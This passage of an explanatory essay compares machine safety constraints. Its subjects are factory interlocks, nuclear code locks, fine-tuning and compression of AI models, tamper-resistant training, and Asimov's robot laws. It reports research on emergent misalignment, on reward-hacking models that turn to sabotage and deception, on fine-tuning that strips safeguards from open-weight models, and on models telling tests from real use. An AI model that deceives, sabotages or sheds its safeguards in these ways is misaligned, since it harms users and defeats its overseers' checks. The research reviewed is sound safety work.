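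The fine-tuning data here included malicious examples, however. When Tan and colleagues used clean Alpaca data, the score was only 3.07 even without the repair. Qi and colleagues had found a much larger effect with the same model and data but a different test and training procedure, so how far harmless data weakens a model evidently depends on how it is trained and tested. A small share of malicious examples caused most of the damage, since increasing it from 5 to 20 per cent only raised the score from 40 to 51. A company that gathers training data from its own records could include a few such examples without noticing.

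### A narrow task that changes everything else

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for code with code containing an undisclosed security hole. The training data did not discuss ethics or people. They then asked the model open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

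The researchers then trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user explained that they needed the code for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot have caused the hostility. The earlier copy seems to have become hostile because of what its examples implied about an assistant who would secretly give someone bad code.

Work on the causes has mostly supported this explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) compared the model's internal activity before and after such training. One pattern that had become stronger was typical of text spoken by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misbehaving one. Training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour.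 A constraint tied to a character can therefore be lost when training changes the character, just as Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name.

This explains what changes in the model, but not why training changes so much when it could have taught bad coding alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but this takes extra training to hold the rest of its behaviour in place. The model can fit the training examples with a smaller change to its weights by becoming generally harmful, and training tends to find small changes first.

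Most people adapting a model would not train it on code with hidden flaws, so this is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning. It is more relevant when developers don't know their training data are bad. Much real code contains security holes, though usually mixed with sound code. The experiment used only flawed examples. Developers can also teach a model bad habits by scoring its work carelessly. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to sabotage and deceive. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, much as it did in the security-class experiment.

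### Whether retesting is enough

Li and colleagues recommend testing a model's safety after every change, then accepting, adjusting or reversing the change. This takes few resources and would have caught Llama-3.2-1B's loss of 14 refusals. It also puts the work on whoever made the change, as the EU's machinery rules do for a substantial modification.

As with weapon parts, a short run of successful tests leaves much doubt. A model that handles 100 test requests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, and the result applies only to requests of the same kind. The test also has to use the version that will go into service. If a company fine-tunes a model, then prunes and quantises it, test results from the fine-tuned version do not carry over to the smaller one.

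Testers also need to know what to look for. After the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had done and found that the fault appeared only when someone edited a prescription quickly, as an experienced operator does. An AECL engineer still could not reproduce it until Hager explained this to him. Similarly, testing on the Ariane 4's flight path would not have exposed the fault on the Ariane 5.

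Emergent misalignment raises the same difficulty for AI models. Betley and colleagues found that models they trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests. A company that retested only refusals would have passed these models. It would have needed to ask them about subjects unrelated to the change, and it can't ask about everything.

The measurements of compression also cover only text. A robot's constraints include keeping its grip on a hot pan, and testing whether it refuses requests for bomb-making instructions gives little evidence that it will. Gao and colleagues warn that rounding a robot's weights might make its movements less precise. Only a test on the robot itself, with its real load and stopping distances, would show whether those movements are still safe.

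For these reasons it is safer to keep an independent protection as well, and to list the conditions it relies on so that someone can check them in the new setting. Nobody had tested the Therac-20 for the error that killed patients in Tyler, but its protective circuits dealt with the error, and only a few fuses blew.

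## Tampering: whether a constraint can hold against the machine's owner

A person who tampers with a constraint wants to be rid of it, unlike the people who fitted the heavier tool to the factory arm or most companies that shrink an AI model to fit it on a phone. The tamperer can keep trying until the constraint gives way, and one who owns the machine, or works on it every day, also has time and privacy. Much depends on why the person wants the constraint gone. In factories the reason is usually ordinary, and engineers can sometimes eliminate it.

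### How often workers bypass guards

Germany's accident insurers have surveyed bypassed guards twice. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the first survey, which collected estimates from about a thousand people who work in or around metalworking factories, most of them inspectors and safety specialists. The insurers' federation HVBG, now part of DGUV, published the results. On average, respondents thought that nearly 37 per cent of protective devices were out of action permanently or some of the time. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the permanent share as 14 per cent and the temporary share as 23. All these figures are based on opinion. The factories' own safety specialists gave a lower figure than the average, just under a third.

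DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey of 839 people, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 10 per cent of them permanently, and 57 per cent of respondents thought the practice had become rarer over ten years. The survey covered every industry, however, and respondents from wood and metal companies put the share at 39.6 per cent. It also counts a whole machine as soon as one of its safeguards is out of action, so the same amount of tampering gives a higher figure than in the older survey. Tampering in metalworking may therefore have declined somewhat, but probably by less than a fall from 37 to 27 per cent suggests.

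### Why workers do it

In the first study inspectors also examined 202 machines with a bypassed device and asked the operators what they gained from it. According to the full report on DGUV's website, about a quarter named faster work or higher output, and roughly as many wanted to see what the machine was doing, which the guard prevented. In 9 per cent of cases the operators said they could not do the work at all without the bypass. The inspectors partly agreed, finding that 30 to 40 per cent of the machines with a device bypassed for automatic running or for setting up offered no safe way to do the task.

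Most of these machines were not old, since 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later. Disabling the device took about 12 minutes on average, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the factory that it was possible. Workers who bypassed a device for a special task left it bypassed during normal running 69 per cent of the time. The inspectors could record only what they noticed or what workers told them, so the sample probably contains too few hidden cases, such as software changes.

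Operators also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. Operators' experience is misleading here. Suppose a bypassed gate leads to an accident once in 5,000 shifts. A worker on 230 shifts a year has about a four in five chance of seeing no accident in five years, and a worker who sees none will reasonably conclude that the gate was never needed. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses at the 202 machines, though the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them.

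Managers often know about bypassed safeguards. In the newer survey, half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of one, and only 17 per cent could rule it out. Companies that tolerated bypassing had disabled safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent at other companies. Of the companies that tolerated it, 36.8 per cent had had an accident as a result, compared with 17.9 per cent of the others. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because managers are also more likely to hear about bypassing where it is common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, mentions an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed devices, some of them fatal.

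### Taking away the reason

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, puts more weight on the worker's motive for defeating a switch than on making the switch harder to defeat. In an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) called the possibility of defeat "primarily attributable to shortcomings in the design of the machine" and noted that an extra operating mode can remove the temptation. The relevant chapter title in ISO (2013) still referred to minimising "defeat possibilities". In the current edition, the chapter is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute.

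The 2013 edition already included a way to assess the motive for bypassing a guard, according to a summary of the changes by the sensor maker SICK. The designer lists every task done at the machine, from normal running to clearing a jam, and checks whether each can be done with the guard in force and whether a bypass would make it quicker, easier or more visible. *ISO 14119 (2013)*, by the interlock maker Fortress Safety, describes a four-step process. Designers choose and mount the interlock properly, look for any remaining motive, and try to remove it through the machine's design or an extra operating mode. They have to make the device itself harder to defeat only if a motive remains.

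The factory arm shows why this order makes sense. Suppose castings jam 12 times a shift and each restart takes four minutes. A bypass saves 48 minutes a shift, so a worker who spends 12 minutes on it recovers that time after three jams. If the factory fits a tougher switch that takes an hour to defeat, the worker still recovers the time early in the second shift. Suppose instead that the maker adds a mode in which a worker can clear a jam with the gate open while the arm can move only slowly, and the restart takes 30 seconds. A bypass then saves six minutes a shift, and recovering the 12 minutes takes two shifts, even with the original switch.

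Other evidence points to the machine's design. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) traces much of the bypassing to machines that lack safe ways of setting up, adjusting and finding faults. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, an article on research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also names poor design as a major factor, because operators often found the guards impractical. Little evidence yet shows how well the standard's method, from the 2013 edition, works. Between 2020 and 2022, wood and metal companies still reported bypassed safeguards on about four machines in ten, but many of these machines were probably older than the method, since factories keep machines for decades.

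The EU's new machinery regulation follows the same approach when it allows a special mode for work with a guard open. The approach relies on the worker only wanting to get the job done. It doesn't protect against someone who intends harm. For example, no designer can remove a terrorist's reason for wanting a nuclear weapon to explode.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

A weak link does not stop someone who keeps a nuclear weapon intact, so the United States also fits code locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reconstructs their history from public documents. The locks were first meant to guard against America's allies. In the 1950s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in European countries, and Congress wanted firmer American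 control over them. The same locks would also hinder an invading army, a thief or a rogue American officer.

President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. Officers resented the suggestion that they needed watching, and they feared a lock might fail when they had to use the weapon, which is the always/never problem again. They accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could be kept closer to the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

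The lock is stronger than a gate switch partly because the code is kept outside the weapon, so a thief who takes the weapon does not get the code. The weapon also disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes. If the code has six digits and the weapon allows, say, five attempts, a thief has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it. Without that limit, a thief trying one code every ten seconds could try all million in about 116 days.

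A code lock gives little protection if its owner sets an easily guessed code. By Bellovin's account, the launch code on American land-based missiles in the 1970s was eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that commanders chose it because they feared the real codes might not reach the crews in time, and that it stayed in use until 1977. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, the lock's owner defeated it to avoid a delay, much as the worker at the factory gate did.

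The locks also spread slowly. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none, and in 1981 half of the locks in service were still mechanical combination locks. Before a weapon had a lock, and to a large extent afterwards, its safety depended on guards and restricted access.

A declassified memorandum supporting Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons acknowledged "the limitations of this equipment". It described the locks as probably decisive protection against a single deranged person, but claimed only that they would deter a military unit that held the weapons. A unit has more people, tools and time. Part of the lock's purpose is therefore to hold until somebody else arrives, and it is much less useful if nobody is coming.

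Other countries have relied on custody even more heavily. In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes. The army, the KGB and a political officer shared control of each weapon. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. It paid for helicopters, night-vision and detection equipment, and training rather than locks, because American officials concluded that the law did not allow them to share the locks, and Pakistan suspected that the locks might contain an American off switch.

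### Training a model against its owner

Anyone can copy an open-weight AI model and work on the copy in private for as long as they like. A limit on failed attempts would not help, because a person who ruins one copy can go back to the original file. A separate safety device does not help much either. Companies that run their own models filter requests and answers, but someone who has the model on their own computer can run it without the filter.

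A constraint can therefore survive only if it is in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that researchers can consistently undo ordinary safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do better by simulating the tampering during training. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that makes it forget dangerous knowledge. Then they repeat the following steps up to 750 times:

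1. A program takes copies of the current model and alters each with a short run of hostile fine-tuning, 64 steps long.
2. It measures how much of the safeguard is left in the altered copies.
3. It adjusts the weights of the original so that the next altered copies will keep more of the safeguard.
4. In the same adjustment, it corrects the original for any loss of general ability.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

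λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[ L<sub>TR</sub>(A(θ)) ] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

A(θ) is the model after a simulated alteration A, and E is the average over the alterations in the training set. L<sub>TR</sub> is large when the altered model has lost its safeguard. L<sub>retain</sub> is large when the unaltered model does worse at ordinary text, or when its internal activity on such text drifts from what it was before. The two λ values are the weights on these losses, and for biology, tamper resistance had four times the weight of general ability.

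Step 3 is hard because the program has to calculate how a change in the original would affect a copy that has been through 64 further updates. An exact calculation would trace the effect through every update. TAR instead treats the combined effect of the updates as a fixed shift added to the weights, and applies the correction that would help the altered copy directly to the original.

The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> also mattered. An earlier approach trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible. In the researchers' tests, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated alteration but was low again by the later steps. TAR instead trains the altered model to be as unsure as possible, spreading its probability evenly over the words it might produce next. In the end, the altered model stayed unsure through all 64 steps.

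### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and many were of kinds not used in the TAR training. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent.

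| Subject | Undefended model, % correct | Best earlier defence after tampering, % | TAR after tampering, % | General knowledge before tampering, undefended / TAR, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

After tampering, the TAR models scored close to chance in chemistry and computer security. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points on average, which is a lot for a developer whose model has to compete with others.

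The averages also make TAR look more effective than it would be against an owner. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30 per cent or below, but four raised it to 60 per cent or more, and the best reached 68. An owner who wants the knowledge back can use whichever attack works best, and against that owner TAR lowered the score only from about 71 to 68. The researchers report this weakness and expect that more varied simulated attacks would reduce it. They also say that the method covers only fine-tuning, by attackers who use far less computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch.

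TAR helped less with refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Outside tests

Developers of such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other researchers' tests and concluded that the best defences had lasted only several hundred steps. The gap is narrower than it looks, because one step usually covers several examples (in batches of eight, 4,000 examples make 500 steps), but it remains. Defences that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

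*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of alteration, some hostile and some innocent. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, including TAR. For each pair of model and alteration, a program tried 40 settings, about 7,500 trials in all, and the researchers kept the most harmful result. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full, specific and convincing answer.

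Hossain and colleagues ignored any result in which the model's general ability fell by more than 10 per cent, because a badly broken model may produce answers that look harmful but are useless. Even with that restriction, the worst result was above 0.74 for every one of the 21 models. They conclude that current defences of this kind largely fail. An earlier summary of the project, *TamperBench*, described the defence Triplet as often the most robust, but the best of a weak group can still fail.

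This test is harsher than most of those the defences' inventors ran, and it is closer to the situation of a published model, which thousands of people can try to alter. It still omits some kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to withstand retraining remain weak against tampering that involves no training and takes fewer resources.

### Safety multiplied by capability

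Tests of this sort usually measure a model before and after an attack, so they cannot distinguish a defence that lasted 400 steps from one that lasted 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model every 100 steps over a run of 500. At each point they calculate

score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of questions on dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is safety multiplied by capability, so if safety falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while capability stays at 0.8, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.08. The tamper resistance integral is the sum of this score over the whole run. The published values appear to be averages per step, so the table also gives averages per step for three invented models, each starting with safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.8.

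| Invented model | What happens during 500 steps of tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety falls to 0.1 after 400 steps | 0.59 |
| B | Safety falls to 0.1 after 50 steps | 0.14 |
| C | Capability falls to 0.1 after 50 steps and safety stays at 0.9 | 0.15 |

The score correctly ranks A far above B. But it is nearly the same for B and C, although B ends up as a capable tool without its constraint and C as a useless file. Nuclear weapons designers would consider C a success, because they want an accident to leave a weapon inoperable.

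TAR's result is ambiguous in this way. It came last of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a score of 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The model has a kind of weak link if it works well until someone tampers with it and then falls apart, but it is just a poor product if it was badly damaged before any tampering. An average over the whole run doesn't show which happened. Tamirisa and colleagues measured a general score of about 55 per cent before any tampering, which suggests that much of the collapse came later, but the two teams used different tests.

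The other scores also need careful interpretation. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest score, 0.358, although it had no defence. The safety figure is high for any model that knows little biology, whether or not anyone tried to protect it. The best defended version of Llama 3 scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 questions in each test.

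Even a model that reliably broke under tampering would protect less than a weak link, because a burnt weak link stays burnt, while an owner whose copy of the model breaks can start again from the downloaded file. Such a model would also break for the many people who fine-tune for harmless reasons, unless it could distinguish their changes from hostile ones.

### Paying the cost once

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make tampering more expensive. This is also true of a lock on a weapon or a gate, but each weapon or gate has to be defeated separately, while one person who has altered a model can publish the result. If removing a constraint costs $10,000 and a thousand people download the altered model, the cost comes to $10 per person, and none of them needs any skill. Casper and colleagues say that people have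 already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Developers could create something like the weapon's missing code by keeping back a piece of the model. They could run some of its layers on their own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that nobody could use it without them. Casper and colleagues see these methods as possible stages on the way to a full release, since an owner who needs the developer's server cannot run the whole model. The methods are also immature. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and the encryption methods so far work only on models with tens of millions of weights, while even the small models in these experiments have billions.

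### Leaving the capability out

Removing a safety constraint does less harm if the model has little dangerous ability to begin with. Developers can leave a dangerous subject out of the text a model learns from, instead of training the model not to discuss it. An owner then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and work than bringing back what it already knows.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training, but it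 also removed many harmless documents.

The result is the strongest in this field, but it has limits:

- The filtered models could still answer questions on the subject when a user supplied a textbook or a scientific paper along with them. Many models can now search the web, so ignorance protects less than it would in an isolated model.
- Even 10,000 steps may be cheap. Casper and colleagues put the price of thousands of steps at minutes of computing and tens of dollars. The harder part may be to gather enough good training text, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.
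- Filtering seems to work for a whole field of technical knowledge and much less well for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, or for very narrow topics. It may also depend on the details, because OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on the company's open-weight model gpt-oss.
- Some of the same people wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the review by Casper and colleagues, so the review's praise is not an independent check.

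Hacking is probably harder to leave out of a model's training data than biological weapons. Ordinary text teaches a model little about handling a dangerous virus, but a model that is good at finding faults in programs already has much of the skill a hacker needs. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the open questions because attack and defence draw on closely related skills.

### Which developers protect their open models

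Few developers had reported much protection against tampering by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded open-weight model that each of ten developers released in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, though some meant later stages of training, where filtering probably helps less against tampering. IBM gave the subject a section, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave it a paragraph. Google and Alibaba wrote one to three sentences. DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and the makers of a model called Llada did not mention it.

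None of the ten mentioned training against tampering. Some may have done it without saying so, but a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Part of the reason is that TAR reduces a model's general ability enough for customers to notice, and outside testers can still get past its defence.

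Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its own model, gpt-oss, for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous an altered copy could become. A developer has to learn this before it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's own servers, after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, and people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month.

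## How fiction has shown machines losing their constraints

People who own an open-weight model can remove its constraints, and its developer cannot stop them. The American writer Isaac Asimov imagined the opposite, a constraint built so deeply into a robot that nobody could remove it. By about 1940 he had grown tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. He wrote instead about machines that engineers had designed, and he assumed the engineers would have fitted safeguards.

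### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, spelled out the safeguards as three laws, which in short form are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Only the First Law is a safety constraint. The Second keeps people in control, and the Third protects an expensive machine.

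The laws also vary in strength. In *Runaround* two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive the heat. Speedy costs as much as a battleship, so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. One of the engineers gave the order casually, which makes the Second Law weak. Near the selenium Speedy senses danger and retreats, then the order draws it back, and it ends up running in circles. Asimov gives no formula, but suppose the order pulls with a constant strength A and the danger pushes back with strength B/r² at distance r. The two balance at

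r = √(B/A)

If the manufacturer doubles B, the strength of the self-preservation law, to protect its investment, the robot stops about 41 per cent further from the selenium. The problem is easy to miss because it appears only when a weak order sends the robot somewhere dangerous.

The engineers also find six older robots, which refuse to walk without a human rider. Their makers added this rule to reassure a nervous public, and it works much like the enabling device that a robot technician holds. On Mercury the rule still works as designed, but it endangers the men by forcing them to ride out towards sunlight that their suits can withstand for only 20 minutes.

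In Asimov's early stories, engineers install the laws as safeguards, and he already suggests that damage could not remove them. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes the claim in "Robbie" that a robot would be "completely inoperable" long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. Weapon designers achieve this order of failure with a weak link, but Asimov describes no part that would produce it. Sandia's engineers had a similar belief about damaged weapons, which they gave up after burning some.

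By the time of *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the laws are part of the mathematics of robot brains. A roboticist explains that every design starts from a basic theory that includes them, and that a theory without them would take fifty years to develop. Nobody has tried to develop one in several thousand years. *Asimov on building robots without the First Law* (2023), an online essay that quotes the passage, argues that in our world robots without the laws would soon be common. Real AI developers train the constraint in last, so an owner can remove it and keep the rest of the system.

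### "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov's most detailed account of a lost constraint is "Little Lost Robot", published in March 1947 and reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). It takes place at an asteroid base where physicists are developing a new spaceship drive. Their work briefly exposes them to gamma rays, in doses that are harmless to them but would destroy a robot's brain.

Whenever a physicist entered a gamma field, the nearest robot rushed in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded and the work stopped, but if it was stronger, the base lost the robot. Orders to stay away had no effect, because the First Law outranks the Second. Arguing with the robots didn't work either, because they replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour.

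The government therefore ordered robots with only half of the First Law, which forbade them to harm a person but did not require them to prevent harm from another cause. The manufacturer agreed to make twelve, in return for a fortune and under threat of hostile legislation. It kept the change secret even from Susan Calvin, its chief robot psychologist, and left serial numbers off the whole model line so that nobody could pick out the altered ones.

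Nine months later a tired physicist swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go lose itself. It obeys by joining 62 ordinary robots of the same model on a cargo ship. All 63 then deny having worked at the base.

Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, admits that the altered brains are less stable but considers them safe enough, and nothing has gone wrong until now. Calvin replies that an altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a person without breaking its law, because it would know it was fast enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, the danger would come from gravity, and the robot would be free to do nothing. The missing half of the law had covered a gap in the remaining half, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits covered for an error in its software.

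Calvin tries three tests to find the altered robot:

- In the first, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots leap forward, ten times out of ten. The ordinary ones cannot help it, and Nestor 10 imitates them. Since altered and unaltered robots react alike, the result is worthless, and the chance that any particular robot is Nestor 10 is still 1 in 63.
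- In the second, Calvin puts electric cables in the way and tells the robots that touching them means death. She expects 62 robots to try anyway, but none moves. The night before, one robot had suggested to the others that a robot which died on the way would save nobody, and would be unable to help anyone later.
- In the third, Calvin sits in the chair herself and warns the robots that deadly gamma rays lie between them and her. The rays are really harmless infrared. Ordinary robots of this model can detect radiation but cannot tell one type from another, which Nestor 10 has learned to do at the base. It recognises the infrared and starts forward alone.

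Nestor 10 then advances on Calvin and knocks her down, and a physicist destroys it with five seconds of gamma rays. Calvin does not think it quite attacked her, because "what was left of the First Law was still holding him back". The base agrees to destroy the other altered robots and to use ordinary ones or none.

The cause of the trouble is realistic. As with the factory gate, a constraint kept interrupting work that people believed was safe, so they disabled part of it, and months without an accident seemed to confirm that belief. The second test is realistic in another way, because a plausible argument stopped the 62 ordinary robots from protecting a man even though nobody had altered them. Nestor 10's faked reaction in the first test also has a real counterpart, since AI models are getting better at telling a test from real use.

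### When "human" changes its meaning

Someone can also defeat the First Law by redefining a word in it while leaving the text unchanged. In Asimov's later novels, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that obey all three laws but count only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human. Such a robot can kill a visitor without breaking any of the laws. It would also pass any inspection in which a Solarian ordered it to hurt another Solarian, because it would refuse.

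The bridged gate switch similarly gives a robot arm a false signal that the gate is closed. A machine can also fail to recognise a person without anyone intending it, as the Cruise taxi did with the woman beneath it.

In the 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective works out how a murderer could use robots to kill without altering them. The murderer could order one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Since neither robot knows about the poisoning, neither breaks the First Law. A language model can similarly contribute to a phishing attack by writing a harmless-looking email without being told its purpose.

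### Clarke's thought experiment

Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, treats the stories as a thought experiment that traces the consequences of a design. An engineer, unlike a novelist, has to make sure that every robot has the laws, and Clarke wanted to know how changes to those laws, intentional or not, could be "prevented, detected, and dealt with".

The company did not consult the expert who would have objected to altering robots at the asteroid base. Without serial numbers, the staff could not tell the altered robots from the rest, and Calvin's only certain remedy was to destroy 63 robots worth nearly two million dollars. A record of software versions, like the one the EU's new machinery regulation requires, would have identified Nestor 10 at once, provided the robot could not edit it.

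Clarke also added laws that Asimov's stories seem to assume. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, which amounts to a fail-safe stop. Another forbids it to help build robots that lack the laws. He doubted that a robot could enforce the first of these on itself, because someone outside it has to design and maintain the part that does the checking. He therefore called for audits of the controls, and for human law to settle in advance who is responsible for harm.

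Clarke concludes that the stories disprove Asimov's own premise, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction can't establish that much. Asimov needed a conflict for every plot, and Clarke quotes his relief that he could always find "a new angle" in the wording of the Laws. Stories chosen for their failures can help a designer see how a rule might fail, but not how often it would.

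Clarke warned that a machine's values would be mostly implicit, with effects "scattered across a system", so a later generation would have trouble replacing them. His warning has become more relevant since, because trained AI models store their constraints in this way. Clarke expected such values to be hard to change, and those in a trained model are hard to edit precisely, but even compressing the model can weaken them.

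### A directive that nobody can correct

Four months after publishing "Little Lost Robot", Astounding published Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), a story about a constraint that works too well. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

Underhill, who sells clumsier household robots, quickly loses his business. A humanoid assures him that people no longer need to care for themselves. When he drives through a red light, another tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. One central brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, so destroying a few would not stop the rest.

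Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. He designed them so that no human being could ever misuse them, because a war over one of his discoveries had destroyed his planet. When he realises that they are taking over human life, he cannot correct them either. He tries to destroy their central brain but fails, and the humanoids operate on his own brain so that he wakes up content. Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

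Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, points out that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from another angle rather than going back to hostile ones. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the two writers and finds the same basic rules in both. In Asimov's laws, too, protecting people comes before obeying them. The film *I, Robot* (2004) has Asimov's title, but its plot, in which a central computer decides that people must be protected from themselves, is closer to Williamson's.

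The difficulty with Asimov's First Law is its second half, which requires a robot to prevent harm. A robot can obey a ban on causing harm by standing still, but it has no safe state if it must also prevent harm, because somebody is always at risk of something. Real safety devices mostly enforce only the ban. The F-16's ground-collision system does rescue people, but the pilot can switch it off.

The philosopher Tom Sorell applies Asimov's First Law to care robots in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (2017). An elderly person may reasonably decide that a steep walk is worth the risk of a fall. A robot that respected the decision would break the First Law, which forbids robots to let humans come to harm through inaction.

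Sledge had worried about misuse and not about his own mistakes. Let m be the chance that someone misuses a way of changing the constraint, and M the harm that follows. Let e be the chance that the constraint itself turns out to be wrong, and E the harm if nobody can then correct it. It is better to leave a way in if

e·E > m·M

Sledge in effect assumed that e was zero. Engineers rarely do, and usually leave an opening and control who can use it. A nuclear weapon's strong link opens to one signal, and airlines could restore the earlier software on their A320s within days. If Airbus had made the faulty version impossible to replace, the protection against tampering would have kept the fault in the aircraft.

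Tamper-resistant training for AI models raises a similar problem. A model that resists a stranger's fine-tuning will probably resist some of its developer's corrections too. Unlike Sledge, the developer can go back to a copy saved before that training, but the developer cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

Leaving a way to change a machine's constraints has its own risks, and "Little Lost Robot" is about one of them. The manufacturer removed half of the First Law at the government's request, so a lock that opened only for authorised people would not have prevented the change.

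### Damage, new jobs and switches in later stories

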